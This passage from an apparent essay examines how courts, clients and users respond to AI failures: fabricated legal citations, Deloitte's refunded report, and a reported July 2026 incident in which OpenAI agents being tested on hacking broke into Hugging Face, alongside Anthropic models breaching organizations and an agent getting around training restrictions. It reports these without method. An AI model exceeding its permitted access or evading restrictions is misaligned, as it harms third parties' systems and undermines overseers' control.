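Of all institutions, courts have the longest record of responding to unchecked AI output. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have since punished lawyers for similar filings, and have treated the invented material as the lawyers' failure to check their work rather than an excusable error by the tool.

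Some judges added rules. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar rule but decided in 2024 not to adopt it, leaving lawyers' existing duties in place.

These responses raised the penalty for not checking without banning the technology. Suppose a lawyer values her time at $300 an hour and needs an hour to look up every citation in a brief. If a judge is certain to notice an invented case and fine her $5,000, checking pays once more than 6 percent of her unchecked briefs would contain one. Damage to her reputation would lower that threshold. Looking up a case is also much easier than writing a brief, so the model in the last section predicts that she will check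 the citations and keep using AI.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of court filings containing AI errors, had recorded several hundred by the end of 2025, more than two years after the New York case made headlines. Part of the increase must reflect wider use of AI and more people looking for mistakes. Still, a well-publicized failure and the threat of punishment did not make all lawyers start checking at once.

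A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of companies in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues also discuss. It held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answer.

### Deloitte's refund

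In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department, according to the Associated Press. The report reviewed a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. It cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quote from a judge. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a scholar he knew of with a book he had never heard of. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system.

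The department published the corrected report and said that its substance and recommendations had not changed. In the same week, Deloitte and Anthropic announced that Deloitte would make Claude, Anthropic's AI system, available to more than 470,000 employees. The embarrassment didn't stop this very large expansion, but the companies must have negotiated it before the refund became news, so it doesn't show that Deloitte weighed the failure and decided to go ahead anyway.

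The client had paid for expert judgment, and the refund dealt with one bad piece of work. Other clients couldn't learn from it whether their own reports had the same problem. If many of them had rechecked their reports or refused to accept AI-assisted ones, the reaction would have been much closer to the fear that spread through the commercial paper market.

### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

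The most alarming recent failure was in how AI agents behaved, not in faulty work that a user had relied on. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The most visible withdrawal came from the developers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic halted some outside evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had breached three organizations during tests. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after another of its agents got around restrictions during training.

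These responses were aimed at particular activities and the newest models, while the companies' existing products stayed on sale. This was reasonable, because most users learned very little from the incident about the quality of the answers they were getting. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarize reports, for example, had no new reason to think the summaries were wrong. The incident was much more relevant to companies that give agents access to their computers.

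The experiments on harmful behavior suggest that people blame AI systems in general for what one of them does. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 had trouble telling errors from deception. They thought it about equally likely that the consistently wrong model had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

### What a billion users can and can't tell us

OpenAI's user figures show no mass departure from AI in the eleven weeks after the July intrusion. More than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT in 2025, according to a study that Jones and colleagues cite. OpenAI's weekly users approached 1 billion in July 2026, and the stated figure was 1.2 billion by September 29.

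But a total can grow while many people leave. If 100 million of the billion users in July had quit and 300 million new ones had joined, OpenAI would still have had 1.2 billion in September. We also don't know how fast the number would have grown without the incident, or how many users had heard of it.

The number of weekly users is an especially poor measure of caution at work. The same 2025 study found that about 30 percent of ChatGPT messages were related to paid work. If people had cut those messages by a third, total messages would have fallen by about 10 percent. The number of weekly users might not have fallen at all, because someone who stops using ChatGPT for client reports but keeps asking it for recipes still counts as a weekly user.

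The total also does not distinguish users who read every answer carefully from those who copy answers without reading them. To detect whether people started checking after a failure, we would need to follow the same people before and after it and record what they verified. The code review records that He and colleagues studied could show this for one software firm, but they end in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face.
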